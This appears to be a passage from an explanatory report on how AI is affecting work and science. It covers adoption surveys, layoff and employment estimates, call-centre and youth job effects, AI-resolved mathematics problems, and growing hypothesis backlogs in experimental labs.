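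His evidence is mostly historical, but he also points to the gap between what people could use AI for and what they do use it for. Some of this gap comes from product design. According to the guide, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. People had been paying for an ability they didn't use because they had to select it from a menu. In other cases, businesses need help fitting AI into their work. The guide describes OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to provide personalised advice on pesticides.

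A Northeastern University survey suggests that people may be leaving much of AI's potential unused. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in all US states during the summer for *AI and Time at Work*. Among workers, 55% used AI for work less than once a month. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

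These figures imply that AI saves an average of at least about one hour a week across all workers (0.09 × 8 + 0.24 × 1 ≈ 0.96). If every current user saved eight hours, the average would be 3.6 hours, even without new users or better models. That is probably too hopeful, because the people who save most may have jobs that suit AI well. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. The estimates are also self-reported, and the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

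The view that current models are enough is weak on reliability. Narayanan lists unreliability among the barriers that no model release will remove, but a better model could well be more reliable, so this barrier depends at least partly on capability. Current models are probably enough to change a lot of work in which a person checks the result, but there is less reason to think they are enough where nobody checks it.

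Nobody can properly test the view while companies keep releasing stronger models. If productivity rises in 2028, economists will struggle to tell how much of the gain came from people learning to use the models of 2026 and how much came from newer models.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that about 25% of US business establishments use AI, according to Goldman Sachs' analysis of a Census Bureau survey. Most businesses, then, have not adopted AI even in a limited way. The figure doesn't measure how intensively the others use it, since a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated half its paperwork. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025 to cover more kinds of use, so comparisons with earlier figures can mislead.

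Surveys of employees find wider but often occasional use. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup figures accompanying Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. A year earlier, 12% used it daily (The Independent, *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*).

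Half of employees will use AI every day in eight or nine years if daily use keeps rising by 4 percentage points a year, or in about four years if it keeps growing by a third each year. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, which favours the shorter estimate, but two surveys are not enough to tell which estimate is right. The figures also can't show that people work differently. Kemp found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes.

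AI's effect on profits seems to have stopped spreading to more companies, at least for now. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, about the same share as before, even though models had improved enormously in the meantime. This is some evidence against the view that each new generation of models changes the economy quickly. However, the survey counts a 0.1% gain the same as a 10% gain, so the effect could be growing within the same 37% of companies. It also relies on managers' judgement of what caused a change in profits.

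### What the jobs data show

Layoff counts are the most widely quoted evidence but among the least reliable. Goldman Sachs has tracked 208,000 US layoffs that employers announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness did not fall thirtyfold between May and October, so the counts evidently depend on which companies made announcements and what reasons they gave.

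Counts of layoffs attributed to AI could overstate or understate its effect on jobs. Narayanan says that in every case he and Kapoor examined, a software company that blamed AI for layoffs was also under financial pressure. But the counts leave out jobs that a company never advertises because AI does the work.

Estimates of total employment avoid some of these problems. Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing US job growth by about 25,000 a month by replacing work and adding about 9,000 by helping workers, a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month. That is roughly 190,000 a year, out of about 160 million US jobs. The estimate depends on a judgement of what employment would have been without AI. Building data centres has also created jobs, and construction employment is now 319,000 above its broader trend since 2022. A slowdown in construction could therefore make AI's effect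 on jobs look suddenly worse.

Goldman expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over a decade. That averages 125,000 a month, five times the number of jobs Goldman estimates AI is replacing now. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because a displaced worker may find another job quickly, but most of the effect Goldman expects hasn't happened yet.

The effects are much larger in some occupations. According to Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*, call centre employment is below its historical trend by 39% in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Call centres meet the four conditions unusually well. Companies already record and measure every conversation, they can send simple requests to AI and difficult ones to people, and the work isn't physical. But these gaps don't prove that AI caused them, because companies can also move call centres abroad or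 replace calls with websites.

Young workers seem to have felt the effects first. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab see no mass displacement across the economy, but they find lower employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because companies hire fewer of them. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that since 2025, people who lost jobs that AI had probably affected have searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later.

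The survey had no question about whether AI was responsible, so Goldman had to guess who belonged in this group. It chose the 30% of laid-off workers who scored highest on a measure combining their occupation's exposure to AI, their industry's use of AI, and whether their employer had eliminated their position. Using the same measure, Goldman found no significant difference for people who lost their jobs before 2023. This makes AI a more plausible cause, though a hiring slump at technology companies could produce a similar pattern.

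Companies that use AI are still more likely to add staff than cut it. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 11% of employers using AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year, and more than three times as many had added staff. Only some of those that made cuts named AI as a major reason. The survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because successful companies may be more willing to try new technology, and they may have taken business from competitors that had to cut staff.

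The data show that employment has not suddenly collapsed, but it could still change rapidly later. Most of the figures describe how people used models that were already several months old, and the earliest effect may be that employers hire fewer young people.

### Why mathematics changed first

AI has already transformed mathematics within months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025.

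Mathematics meets all four conditions almost fully. A program can check a proof, so success in a test is the same as success in practice. The work can also be very cheap. In August, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices it charges customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the proofs into a form that a computer could check. No institution had to reorganise before a result counted as proved, and nobody had to build or test anything physical.

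Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom collected the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and worked out the most sensible version of those that were ambiguous or unclear. This preparation lets an AI attack the problems directly, but few other fields have such a list. The number of solved problems can also overstate recent progress. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the record.

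The count of 32 also can't show that mathematics as a whole has sped up as much. AI companies had a strong reason to choose famous problems, since solving one brings publicity. Besides solving problems, mathematicians decide which questions are interesting, develop theories and explain results to each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human understanding is part of the purpose of science, so AI that goes straight from a problem to its solution leaves some of the work undone. People would then have to extract a usable explanation from a proof they didn't write.

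### Where the work piles up in other sciences

Most other sciences need experiments, and there AI seems to have mainly shifted the bottleneck to testing hypotheses. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

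Suppose a laboratory thinks of 10 testable ideas a month and can test 8, so its backlog grows by 2 a month. AI raises the number of ideas to 20, but it helps only with planning and analysis and the equipment stays the same, so the laboratory can now test 9. The number of ideas has doubled, but the laboratory produces only 12.5% more results, and its backlog grows by 11 a month.

A longer backlog can still be useful if it gives scientists better ideas to choose from. If the laboratory used to find something important in one test out of eight and AI helped it pick ideas that were twice as likely to work, it would make more than twice as many important discoveries with almost the same number of tests. The survey can't show whether this is happening, because its questions were about scientists' time and backlogs, and the value of a discovery often becomes clear only years later.

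Science also won't necessarily progress faster if each scientist produces more papers and ideas. Narayanan points out that individual researchers had become more productive even before these tools, while science as a whole had slowed by most measures. He worries that AI could make this worse, because scientists who use the same few models may pursue similar ideas. If ten laboratories each save seven hours a week and use them to test the same hypothesis, each will look more productive, but together they may learn little more than one would alone.
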